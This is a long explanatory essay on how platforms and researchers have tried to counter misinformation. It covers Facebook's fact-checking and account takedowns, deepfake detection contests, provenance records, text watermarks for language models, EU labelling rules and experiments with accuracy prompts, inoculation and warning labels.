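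Facebook replaced the flag with fact-checkers' articles, shown beneath the story under the heading "Related Articles". Lyons reported that people shared a false story less often when it appeared with these articles than when it appeared with the flag.

So Facebook worried that the flags affected what people believed, but it justified replacing them by citing what people shared. Sharing is only a proxy for belief. Someone may believe a story but not share it because friends will see the correction underneath, and someone else may share a story to mock it. Sharing does matter in its own right, since a story that nobody passes on reaches fewer people. Facebook also recorded shares automatically, whereas it could learn what people believed only by asking them.

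Lyons treated the proxy as only part of the problem. Her announcement included new research into how people decide what is accurate, partly to help Facebook measure its success. In FRONTLINE's *Tessa Lyons*, an interview from September 2018, she said that experts did not agree on what misinformation was or how to measure it. Facebook could count false links, the people who saw them or the people who clicked on them, and each count might give a different picture. She had begun the job wondering how long the problem would take to solve, and had concluded that "it's a problem that you contain".

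### Searching for something rare

Lyons also described a choice between sending fact-checkers a few stories that were very likely to be false, which would save their time, and sending a longer list that missed fewer false stories but included more true ones. The choice is difficult when false stories are rare.

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, correctly labels 95% of true items and 95% of false ones. It checks a million items, of which 1,500 (0.15%) are false. It catches 1,425 of the false items, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 998,500 true ones, or 49,925. As a result, fewer than 3% of the items it flags are actually false.

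The 0.15% figure comes from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), which estimates how much of Americans' media diet, including television, is fake news. It is used here only as an illustration and does not measure the share of Facebook posts that were false. Studies that use wider definitions or look at a single platform put the share at roughly 5–10%, according to New York University researchers in Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025). Half of the same classifier's flags would be right if 5% of items were false, and 95% would be right if half were false, as Graham's spam filter assumed.

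If 0.15% of items are false, a classifier that catches 95% of them would also have to classify about 99.86% of the true items correctly for half its flags to be right. Automatically removing every post flagged by the 95% classifier would therefore be a terrible policy. But the same classifier could help fact-checkers, who would find a false item about once in every 36 flagged items, compared with once in every 667 picked at random. This supports Facebook's decision to have software suggest stories and people judge them. It doesn't solve the shortage of people, because at these rates a billion posts a day would produce more than 51 million flags.

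People are also worse at spotting things that are rare. *The news we use*, a 2026 review of psychological research, describes an experiment in which participants saw either 80% real headlines or 80% fake ones. Those who saw mostly real headlines were worse at spotting the fakes. But 35.8% of the studies in the review used equal numbers of real and fake headlines, so their results may not carry over to ordinary reading.

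Given the low estimate, Zuckerberg's first reply seems less absurd than it sounded, though he was talking about Facebook alone. Even a small share of false news can do harm, for example by persuading someone to treat a stroke with a needle. The New York University researchers add that a small number of users, mostly strong partisans, see much more false news than everyone else. They think these users usually held those beliefs already. If so, reducing their exposure would change fewer minds than one would expect from the number of views.

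### What "demonstrably false" left out

Lyons' team defined misinformation as "demonstrably false" information. This gave the checkers a manageable task, but it excluded much of what had alarmed people in 2016. Rogers (2021), in *Marginalizing the Mainstream*, points out that Facebook's category covered conspiracy and pseudo-science sites but not hyperpartisan ones, which can mislead through selection and emphasis. Lyons gave a harder example, in which someone who wants people to care about refugees posts an old photograph as if it were new. The post is misleading, but people have long campaigned this way, and she worried about limiting their speech.

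The definition could also miss the purpose of a false claim. During the 2024 campaign, Trump repeated a false story that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs. Journalists thoroughly checked and corrected it. J.D. Vance, Trump's running mate, then defended creating stories to make the media pay attention. The New York University researchers conclude that the aim was to keep people talking about immigration, which a correction also does. Their argument seems right about this case but applies less well to the stroke hoax, where the danger is simply that someone will believe it.

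Facebook still decided how to act on the outside fact-checkers' ratings. In May 2020 a fact-checking partner rated a climate video by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, as false. It was PragerU's second false rating that month, which should have triggered penalties for repeat offenders under Facebook's policy. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's Preferential Treatment Of US Conservatives Puts Its Fact-Checking Program In Danger*, a Facebook employee intervened and the penalties did not follow.

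### Judging accounts instead of claims

Facebook's security staff could avoid judging what was true by asking whether the people behind an account were who they claimed to be. The case that mattered most to them was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake accounts to influence American politics.

The agency posted about 80,000 items on Facebook between 2015 and 2017, which reached an estimated 126 million users. This estimate does not measure how many people read the posts attentively or were persuaded by them, though it caused great alarm. Over roughly the same period, Americans saw more than 11 trillion posts from Facebook pages. Even if each of the 126 million users had seen ten of the agency's posts, those would have been about 0.01% of the total.

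Before the election, the big platforms had no clear policies on such operations and no team in charge of preventing them, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021). In April 2017 Facebook's security team announced that it would extend its work beyond hacking, malware and scams to attempts to manipulate public debate. A year later Facebook removed a set of pages and accounts "solely because they were controlled by the IRA".

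Facebook soon made this approach more general by banning "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", in which groups of pages or people work together "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing" (quoted by InterAction). If people in Macedonia ran a page while pretending to be Americans, Facebook could remove the page without fact-checking any of its posts. Kalenský observes in *What more could we want from social media platforms* that this also protected the company from the charge of acting as a "Ministry of Truth".

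The method came from spam detection and shared some of its strengths. Investigators can often establish that an account is fake without settling a political argument. By 2018 Facebook was blocking millions of attempts a day to register fake accounts. Companies also helped one another. When Facebook shared details of about 450 of the Russian accounts, Twitter found 22 matching accounts on its own service. Facebook, Twitter and Google began to publish regular reports of what they had removed, and Twitter released an archive that outside researchers could study.

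François and douek note that no significant foreign campaign disrupted the 2020 American election online, in contrast to 2016. Takedowns may have contributed, but governments and journalists were also far more alert by then, so it is hard to say how much. A count of removed accounts doesn't show whether anyone was less deceived. Twitter told about 1.4 million people that they might have engaged with the Russian accounts, but the platforms soon stopped sending such notices. François and douek found no published evidence on whether the notices had helped.

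The legal scholar evelyn douek made the main objection to the category. In *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), she wrote that deciding what counts as coordinated or inauthentic is "far from a value-free judgment call". Most people who post online try to game the algorithms to some degree, and campaigners, fans and advertisers all coordinate. Coordination and inauthenticity are matters of degree, so somebody has to choose where to draw the line, and on Facebook that was the company.

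In September 2020, the Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, an American conservative group, had organised large numbers of users to post comments that cast doubt on the electoral process and played down Covid-19. Facebook and Twitter took down accounts. But McGregor (2020) pointed out in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in a coordinated way. A rule against coordination would apply to many of these campaigns, but a rule against fake accounts would not cover those that recruit real people.

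Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour required fake accounts. The company acknowledged that many deceptive efforts therefore fell outside it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. Facebook had seen influence operations copy real people's posts, and real people share images the operations had made. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) likewise describes how organised operations blend into the spontaneous activity of an online crowd, so removing the fake accounts leaves the rest of the crowd in place.

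François and douek call the platforms' disclosure regimes "somewhat arbitrary". Facebook, Twitter and Google each used a different name for the offence and defined it differently, which made their reports hard to compare. They also argue that vague rules gave companies perverse incentives in deciding which operations to look for and report.

These objections show that Facebook still had to make value judgements after it moved from judging claims to judging accounts. Outsiders found these judgements harder to examine, because a fact-checker publishes an article explaining a rating, while the company that removes an account holds most of the evidence that it was part of a network. The objections don't show that Facebook was wrong to remove the Russian accounts, which few people would defend.

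### The team that worked on bias

The security framing also directed attention towards outsiders. Giglietto's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* summarises a 2025 critique by the researcher Hurcombe, who thinks the phrase in its title helped Facebook place responsibility on others and distracted people from the platform's design.

News Feed ranked posts partly by engagement (clicks, shares, comments and similar actions), which served as a proxy for what people found meaningful. Lyons told FRONTLINE where this proxy failed. People were very likely to click on sensational headlines, but such headlines were also their most common complaint when Facebook asked what they disliked about News Feed. A false story could also rise because people clicked on it or shared it in astonishment.

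In 2018 Facebook set up a team to study how its algorithms affected society. The journalist Karen Hao described the team's history in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021). The team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had helped to spread machine learning throughout the company. One early proposal was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them.

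In August 2018 Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that social media companies were biased against conservatives. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero three weeks later, and after the meeting the team's top priority was bias in AI, meaning software that treats some groups unfairly. For example, an advertising system may show job openings to white users but not to minorities. The team, which later became part of Responsible AI, built a tool that compared a model's accuracy for different groups of people.

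This was a real problem, and Facebook had checked almost none of its thousands of models for it. But misinformation and polarisation were outside the team's remit. Hao found that neither this team nor any other had a mandate to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation. Engineers still tested each new model for its effect on engagement and discarded it if engagement fell too far. An earlier task force had found that maximising engagement was linked to polarisation. The task force described some of its proposed remedies as "antigrowth", and most were not pursued.

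Hao also reports a dispute about how to make a misinformation detector fair. Suppose one political group posts 200 false stories and another posts 100, and the detector catches 90% of each. It will penalise 180 posts from the first group and 90 from the second. The Responsible AI team's guidance accepted such a difference if the first group really did post more misinformation. But members of Facebook's policy team wanted the detector to affect conservatives no more than liberals. In this example, that would mean letting through 90 of the 180 posts. A former researcher told Hao that these members had blocked a medical misinformation detector for this reason, although it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

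Facebook rejected Hao's explanation that it had chosen to work on bias to protect its growth and prepare for regulation. A spokesperson said the company had set up the team because this was "the right thing to do". The company also said it divided work on misinformation among the teams with the relevant expertise. A spokesperson for the policy team denied a pattern of blocking such projects and said the press had mischaracterised individual cases. Quiñonero told Hao that his team could not study everything.

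Much of Hao's account of what happened inside Facebook comes from former employees who spoke anonymously, and her claim about motives is an inference. The team's remit is better established, since Quiñonero agreed that changing the ranking systems was not his team's job. The team did not claim that reducing bias would reduce misinformation, so its own work did not narrow the problem, but Facebook's use of that work could have. Hao writes that the company regularly pointed to Quiñonero's efforts, among others, when it tried to repair its reputation after scandals over privacy and false news. Anyone who took progress on bias as an answer to those concerns would have substituted a smaller problem for the larger one.

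### Trust and safety becomes a profession

The people who dealt with abuse on platforms day to day came to call their work "trust and safety". Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated team for it, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the field's professional association, TSPA. Individual administrators deleted comments or blocked users as they saw fit. Their decisions were often inconsistent, and users frequently had no written rules and no way to appeal.

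In Techdirt's *A Natural History Of Trust & Safety*, the lawyer Alex Feerst describes how that changes. A new company receives a complaint that doesn't fit anywhere else, perhaps from someone whose former partner has posted naked photographs of them. One employee cares enough to decide what to do. After a second complaint, that employee has to consider whether the two decisions were consistent. Users begin to appeal to the person who made the original decision, so the company hires someone else. Before long it has "a miniature legal system", with rules, precedents and evidence.

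By the mid-2010s the largest social media companies employed hundreds of people in trust and safety, along with thousands of contractors, as Citron and Waldman recount in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026). The field gained conferences, a journal and a professional organisation with more than two thousand members. Companies published their rules, let users contest decisions and issued reports on what they had removed. Some, including Twitter and Airbnb, set up advisory boards, and in 2020 Facebook created and funded an independent Oversight Board. Specialists could also add a warning to a post or make it less visible instead of deleting it.

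These procedures were useful even where they didn't change what anyone believed. A user who lost an account could find out which rule applied and ask for a second person to review the case. A publisher whose article was rated false could correct it and recover its audience. The procedures also made disagreement easier to manage, because people who disagree about a decision may still agree that the company should give reasons and apply its rules to everyone. Exceptions such as PragerU's did so much damage because they undermined that agreement.

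Feerst did not expect the work to end. He thought the complaints came from "being human", which he called "a condition to be managed". The Conversationalist (2021) made the point more sharply, accepting some moderation as a "stopgap measure" but urging lawmakers to look at schools, money in politics and failing democratic institutions. Weinberg had similarly defended technical fixes as a way to gain time for deeper changes. A moderation team can provide some time, but it has no power over schools or elections, so others would have to make those changes.

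Technology companies have recently dismissed many trust and safety staff and removed some safety features. Citron, who advised such companies for years, and Waldman, who studied them from outside, argue that the field is changing rather than collapsing. New laws, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, require platforms to do more about harmful content, and trust and safety teams increasingly work to show that the platforms comply. Citron and Waldman say this paperwork has replaced much of the earlier collaboration on making online spaces healthier.

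## Deepfakes, 2018 to today: detection, watermarks and records of origin

In late 2017, while Facebook was building its system for false stories, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. "Deepfake" soon came to mean any realistic picture, video or recording made or altered with AI. In *Deep Fakes*, first circulated in 2018, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a well-timed fake could swing an election or set off violence, as well as ruin the person it depicted.

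People feared that deepfakes would make viewers believe in events that had never happened. Such false beliefs are hard to measure, but engineers can easily measure how often software tells a swapped face from a real one. They also wanted such software because forensic experts can examine one important video but not the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. So engineers treated deepfakes, like false news, as a classification problem.

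### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft and a group of universities announced a public contest to detect deepfakes, with prizes worth $1 million. Contestants needed fakes to train their software on, so Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors, who all agreed to let software alter their faces, and used footage of 960 of them. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting 128,154 short clips, of which 104,500 were fakes, mostly face swaps.

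The contest drew 2,114 entrants, who submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Entrants could see their scores on a public test of 4,000 clips, where the best accuracy was 82.56%. Facebook then ran the models on 10,000 unseen clips. Half were fake, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18%, after ranking fourth on the public test. No entrant reached 70% on the hidden clips, so the leader on the public test must have lost at least 12 percentage points.

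Half of the hidden clips came from the internet, and the models performed worst on those. The organisers ranked models by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Lower is better, and a model that gives every clip a 50% chance of being fake scores 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the clips Facebook had made and 0.66 on those from the internet, so it was barely better than that baseline outside the collection it had trained on. The best models still gave a fake from the internet a higher score than a genuine clip about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

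In its announcement, Meta acknowledged that detection was "still very much an unsolved problem" and suggested looking at a video's context and provenance, meaning a verifiable record of the file's origin and edits. Dolhansky and colleagues added that there might be fewer than one deepfake for every million real videos, which would make false alarms an even bigger problem than they are with false news.

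### Detectors against newer generators

The detectors of 2020 looked for traces of a swapped face, but current generators create the whole scene from a written description or a single picture. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors on 2,420 fully generated clips and 271 genuine ones. The generated clips came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Every clip showed one person speaking, as in an interview or a press briefing.

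The main measure was how often a detector rated a fake as more likely to be fake than a genuine clip, where guessing gives 50%. The nine detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older style of fake, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips. On videos from Grok Imagine, one detector rated the genuine clip as the likelier fake in 86% of comparisons.

Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, did little better, recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the genuine clips. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so viewers of a longer video might notice more. People and software failed on different fakes. Volunteers spotted only 25% of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, had built from a real opening frame, about as often as they mistook genuine clips for fakes. Several detectors did comparatively well on the same clips.

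All nine detectors were trained on a collection published in 2019, so the test mainly shows how poorly detectors trained on old data handle newer fakes. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%, although its training data included no Veo clips. Its score on another generator, Kling 3.0, did not improve, and retraining on LTX clips made the detector slightly worse on average. Retraining can therefore help, but somebody has to keep collecting new fakes without knowing in advance which ones will improve detection.

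Commercial products have also struggled outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Ordinary copying blurs and compresses files, which causes further errors. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* calls a detector "nearly worthless in the real world" if slight damage to an image defeats it.

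### Signed records of origin

The maker of a file can attach evidence of where it came from, instead of leaving others to search it for signs of forgery. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write a common standard for this evidence.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image. It puts the hash into a record along with details such as the time and the camera model. Then it signs the record with a secret number and attaches a certificate that identifies whose number it is.

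When an editor crops the picture, the old hash no longer matches, so the editing software writes a new record that lists the crop, includes the camera's record and carries the software's own signature. A reader's browser can recalculate the hash, check the signatures and see whether the certificates come from issuers on a trusted list. If anyone has changed the picture since the last signature, the check fails.

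A successful check shows that the file is unchanged since that signature and that the holder of a particular key vouched for the details. It doesn't show that the details are correct. For example, the photographer could have pointed the camera at a screen. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates.

A missing record of origin proves almost nothing, because most cameras don't create one, screenshots don't preserve it, and platforms often discard it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a valid record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real.

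### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive when someone removes the attached record. In pictures, it is usually a faint pattern across the pixels that only a matching detector can read. In text, the software embeds the signal by adjusting the choice of words.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and makes green ones somewhat more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 green ones. The test for a text with *g* green words is:

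*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

A 200-word text with 140 green words scores 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7, which an ordinary text would reach by chance roughly once in a hundred million times. If someone rewrites it until only 110 words are green, the score falls to 1.4, and about one in eleven ordinary texts would score at least that high. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any such watermark without noticeably spoiling the content.

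A watermark is therefore good evidence that a particular company's AI produced or edited something, but the lack of one is poor evidence that a person did, because someone may have removed the watermark or used a generator that never added one. Wider adoption would help with the second problem. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, writes that Google has been working with OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia, among others, on its SynthID watermark.

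Both methods can help show where a file came from, but not whether a claim made with it is true. A charity may illustrate a true report with an AI-made picture, and someone may put a false caption on a photograph with a valid signature. If the record survived, its signed date would expose an old flood photograph passed off as new, but it would not correct a false claim about who caused the flood.

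### Cheap fakes

Many deceptive videos involve no AI. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Britt Paris and Joan Donovan of the research institute Data & Society described how people can mislead viewers by speeding up, slowing down or cutting footage with ordinary editing software, or by using a new caption to present it as something else. In May 2019, someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk, and it drew millions of views. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged the video, because it contained no deepfake.

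The detection contest excluded such videos. Dolhansky and colleagues reserved "deepfake" for face swaps made with a neural network and called fakes made without machine learning "cheapfakes". That was reasonable for a contest, which needs clear labels, but less so for a platform's rules. In January 2020 Facebook banned misleading videos only if AI had produced them and they showed people saying words they had not said, so the Pelosi video could stay. Four years later Facebook's Oversight Board ruled on a real clip of President Biden, edited to make him appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. The board found that the clip did not break the rule, but called the rule "incoherent" because it depended on how a video was made rather than on the harm it might do. Facebook's owner, Meta, then began to label a wider range of altered media.

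Paris and Donovan's larger argument was that pictures have never settled disputes on their own. Courts, journalists and experts have always decided which pictures count as evidence, and people with little power have often lost those decisions. A better detector would not change that, and might give more of the power to whoever owned it. The argument is a persuasive account of cheap fakes, but it gives a busy moderator less help than a working detector would.

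### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron pointed out that deepfakes can also help guilty people dismiss real videos as fake, once everyone knows that a convincing video may not be real. They called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, such as an offensive remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician urged supporters to rally against opponents who would say anything.

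Both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when participants had read about the scandal, but they had little effect when participants had watched it on video. The false denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

So the dividend was real, but it came mostly from doubts about written reports, which people could deny long before deepfakes existed. But the experiments took place before the generators in *DF26* appeared, and people may since have become more willing to believe that a video is fake. Public figures have tried claiming that evidence against them is fake. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, an argument the judge found deeply troubling. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally.

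Warnings about deepfakes may add to this problem, because they teach people that videos can be faked. If a detector wrongly flagged genuine footage, a liar could cite the result. A signed original makes a false denial harder to sustain.

### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The accompanying report cited AI and the many elections due in that period. But Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that false content was already plentiful and that demand limited its spread, so making it cheaper to produce would change little.

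The year went largely as they expected. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, found 27 AI-made items that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections, though that figure omits any fake that nobody recognised.

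In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought people could have produced most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI. The false story about Haitian immigrants in Springfield spread without a deepfake.

Some deepfakes were serious attempts to interfere. Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the Irish presidential election, which she went on to win easily. But a fake that appears hours before a close vote could matter even if the average fake does not. Generators have also improved greatly since 2024, though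 better quality does less to weaken Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument, which was about demand for misinformation.

### Courts, newsrooms and consent

Provenance is useful to people whose main question is where an image or video came from, even if it seems a narrow answer to the problem of false belief. A court, for example, needs to know whether a video is what the lawyer presenting it says it is. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity, partly on the basis of photographs from an app called eyeWitness to Atrocities. The app records the time and place of each picture and stores a copy that nobody can alter unnoticed. The judges still had to decide what the pictures proved, but the defence could not easily dismiss them as forgeries.

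Newsrooms have a similar need when strangers send them footage of a war or a disaster. A signed record can save hours of checking, though a journalist who knows its limits will still check the caption. But editors and judges may come to expect one. In *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), the human rights group WITNESS warned that people without a suitable phone might then find it harder to be believed, and that a record of time and place could endanger those filming abuses.

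Proof that a sexual deepfake is fake can help the victim with an employer or relative who believes it is real. But much of the harm remains even when every viewer knows the image is fake, because the person depicted never consented to it, and a watermark or accurate label doesn't change that.

A separate European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, and to anyone within the law's scope who uses AI to make them. It took effect on 2 December 2026. Labelling such an image does not make it lawful, because the test is whether the person consented, not whether anyone was fooled.

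### The European Union's labelling rules

For most other AI content, Europe relies on disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. Organisations and professionals who use the AI must tell people, visibly or audibly, when they show them a deepfake. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

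A voluntary code of practice offers companies one way to comply. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), calls the code's approach "multi-layered". One layer is digitally signed metadata. Google has signed the code. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its model Claude.

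The law leaves two large gaps if the aim is to stop deception. Someone who makes a deepfake for private, unpaid purposes and posts it on social media does not have to label it, although the company behind the generator must still mark its output. The law also defines deepfakes as involving AI, so the slowed Pelosi video would need no label.

Readers may also take a label about origin as a judgement about truth. In experiments by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A law that requires labels on AI content in general will therefore cast some doubt on accurate work, while leaving false captions on genuine photographs unlabelled.

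Generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Europe's common technical standards for the marks are still in draft, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), and some companies do not yet know which standard they will have to meet.

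## Experiments on correcting belief, 2019 to today: how the measure changed the result

Detectors, watermarks and records of origin all act on the content. Psychologists have meanwhile tried to improve the judgement of the person looking at it. Their best-known treatments are accuracy prompts, which remind people to think about whether news is true, "inoculation" games and videos, which warn them about manipulative techniques, and warning labels. Everyone gets the same treatment and it rarely takes more than fifteen minutes, so a platform could give it to millions of people. (Chatbots that reduce belief in conspiracy theories work differently, because they adapt to each person.)

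Researchers have reported successes with all of these treatments, but they measured success differently. Some measured whether people believed false headlines, while others measured whether people would share them or could name the misleading technique in them. A treatment that looks strong on one of these measures can look useless on another.

### Accuracy prompts

People often share headlines they could recognise as false if asked. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) describes two explanations. People may forget to consider accuracy while scrolling, or they may know the story is false and share it anyway, as trolls do. A reminder to consider accuracy should help only in the first case.

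In the usual experiment, researchers ask participants to rate the accuracy of one neutral headline. They then show them true and false headlines and ask how likely they would be to share each one. This accuracy prompt doesn't identify which headlines are false, so a platform could use it without becoming an arbiter of truth, a role Facebook had wanted to avoid.

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) reported that a prompt nearly tripled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines about the pandemic. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) described a replication that found no effect with 701 people, then a small one after the researchers added another 882.

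The best evidence comes from *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022), which combined all 20 experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, published or not. The 26,863 participants said how willing they were to share each headline, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Without an accuracy prompt, average willingness was 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones. With a prompt, it was 0.309 and 0.404.

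Pennycook and Rand estimate from these answers that willingness to share false headlines fell by 10%, and that the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines grew by about 72%. The second figure is much larger because the gap was tiny to begin with. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the 72% may expect the prompt to stop far more false news than it does.

These were also intentions stated in a survey. The group had more direct evidence from a field experiment on Twitter, where prompts improved the quality of the news users shared. But prompts are not meant to correct anyone's beliefs, so a person who sincerely believes a false story can think hard about its accuracy and still share it.

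### Inoculation games and videos

Inoculation theory holds that people can build resistance to persuasion by first meeting a weakened form of it. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed the game *Bad News*, hoped it would act as a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against misinformation. Players pose as producers of fake news and win followers by using six techniques, such as impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) tested the game on 196 people and found that they became better at spotting these techniques in 18 fake headlines.

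The comparison with vaccines sets a high standard because, unlike a vaccine, a lesson about manipulation works only if people remember it and think to apply it while reading something else.

A game also reaches only people who choose to play it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues therefore worked with Google's Jigsaw unit on five videos of about 90 seconds, each explaining one technique (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique.

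The researchers reported most effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. One video explained false dichotomies, which present two options as if they were the only ones. It had an effect of 0.68 on the skill it taught, recognising the technique. The effect was smaller on telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.32) and smallest on the quality of people's sharing decisions (0.22), which the video was meant to improve.

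The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a single headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

Viewers did about 5% better. The effect size was 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. This was just below 0.10, which the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The false dichotomy video exceeded that threshold at 0.13, but the emotional language video reached only 0.05. At around five cents a view, even a small improvement might be worth buying.

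However, every test headline contained a manipulative technique. The researchers left out neutral headlines because each extra question cost money, so they could not tell whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation where there was none. They also did not ask viewers whether the headlines were true. One headline said that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. Someone can learn to spot the false choice in that sentence without getting better at judging whether a reported event took place.

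### Warning labels

A label is more direct because it shows readers what to doubt. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments with posts that contained AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and lowered people's stated willingness to share the posts by less, 0.15 and 0.11. Altay and Gilardi's 2024 study, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also tested labels that marked false headlines as false. Those labels reduced accuracy ratings and willingness to share by similar amounts.

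McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation posts on a simulated social media platform and recorded how they engaged with them. "False" tags and inoculation both reduced engagement, but inoculation reduced it more.

Labels may also change how people read unlabeled posts. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of research on fact-checking, calls this the "implied truth effect". Readers can take a missing label to mean that someone has checked the story and found it accurate.

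Even a slight effect of this kind could matter, because fact-checkers reach so few stories. As an invented example, suppose people see 100 false posts, 10 of them labelled. If the labels cut belief in those 10 by 20 percentage points, people believe two fewer posts on average. But if the absence of labels raises belief in the other 90 by 3 points, people believe 2.7 more, and the labels have done net harm. In an experiment that measured only the labelled posts, the policy would look like a success.

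### Better judgement or more suspicion?

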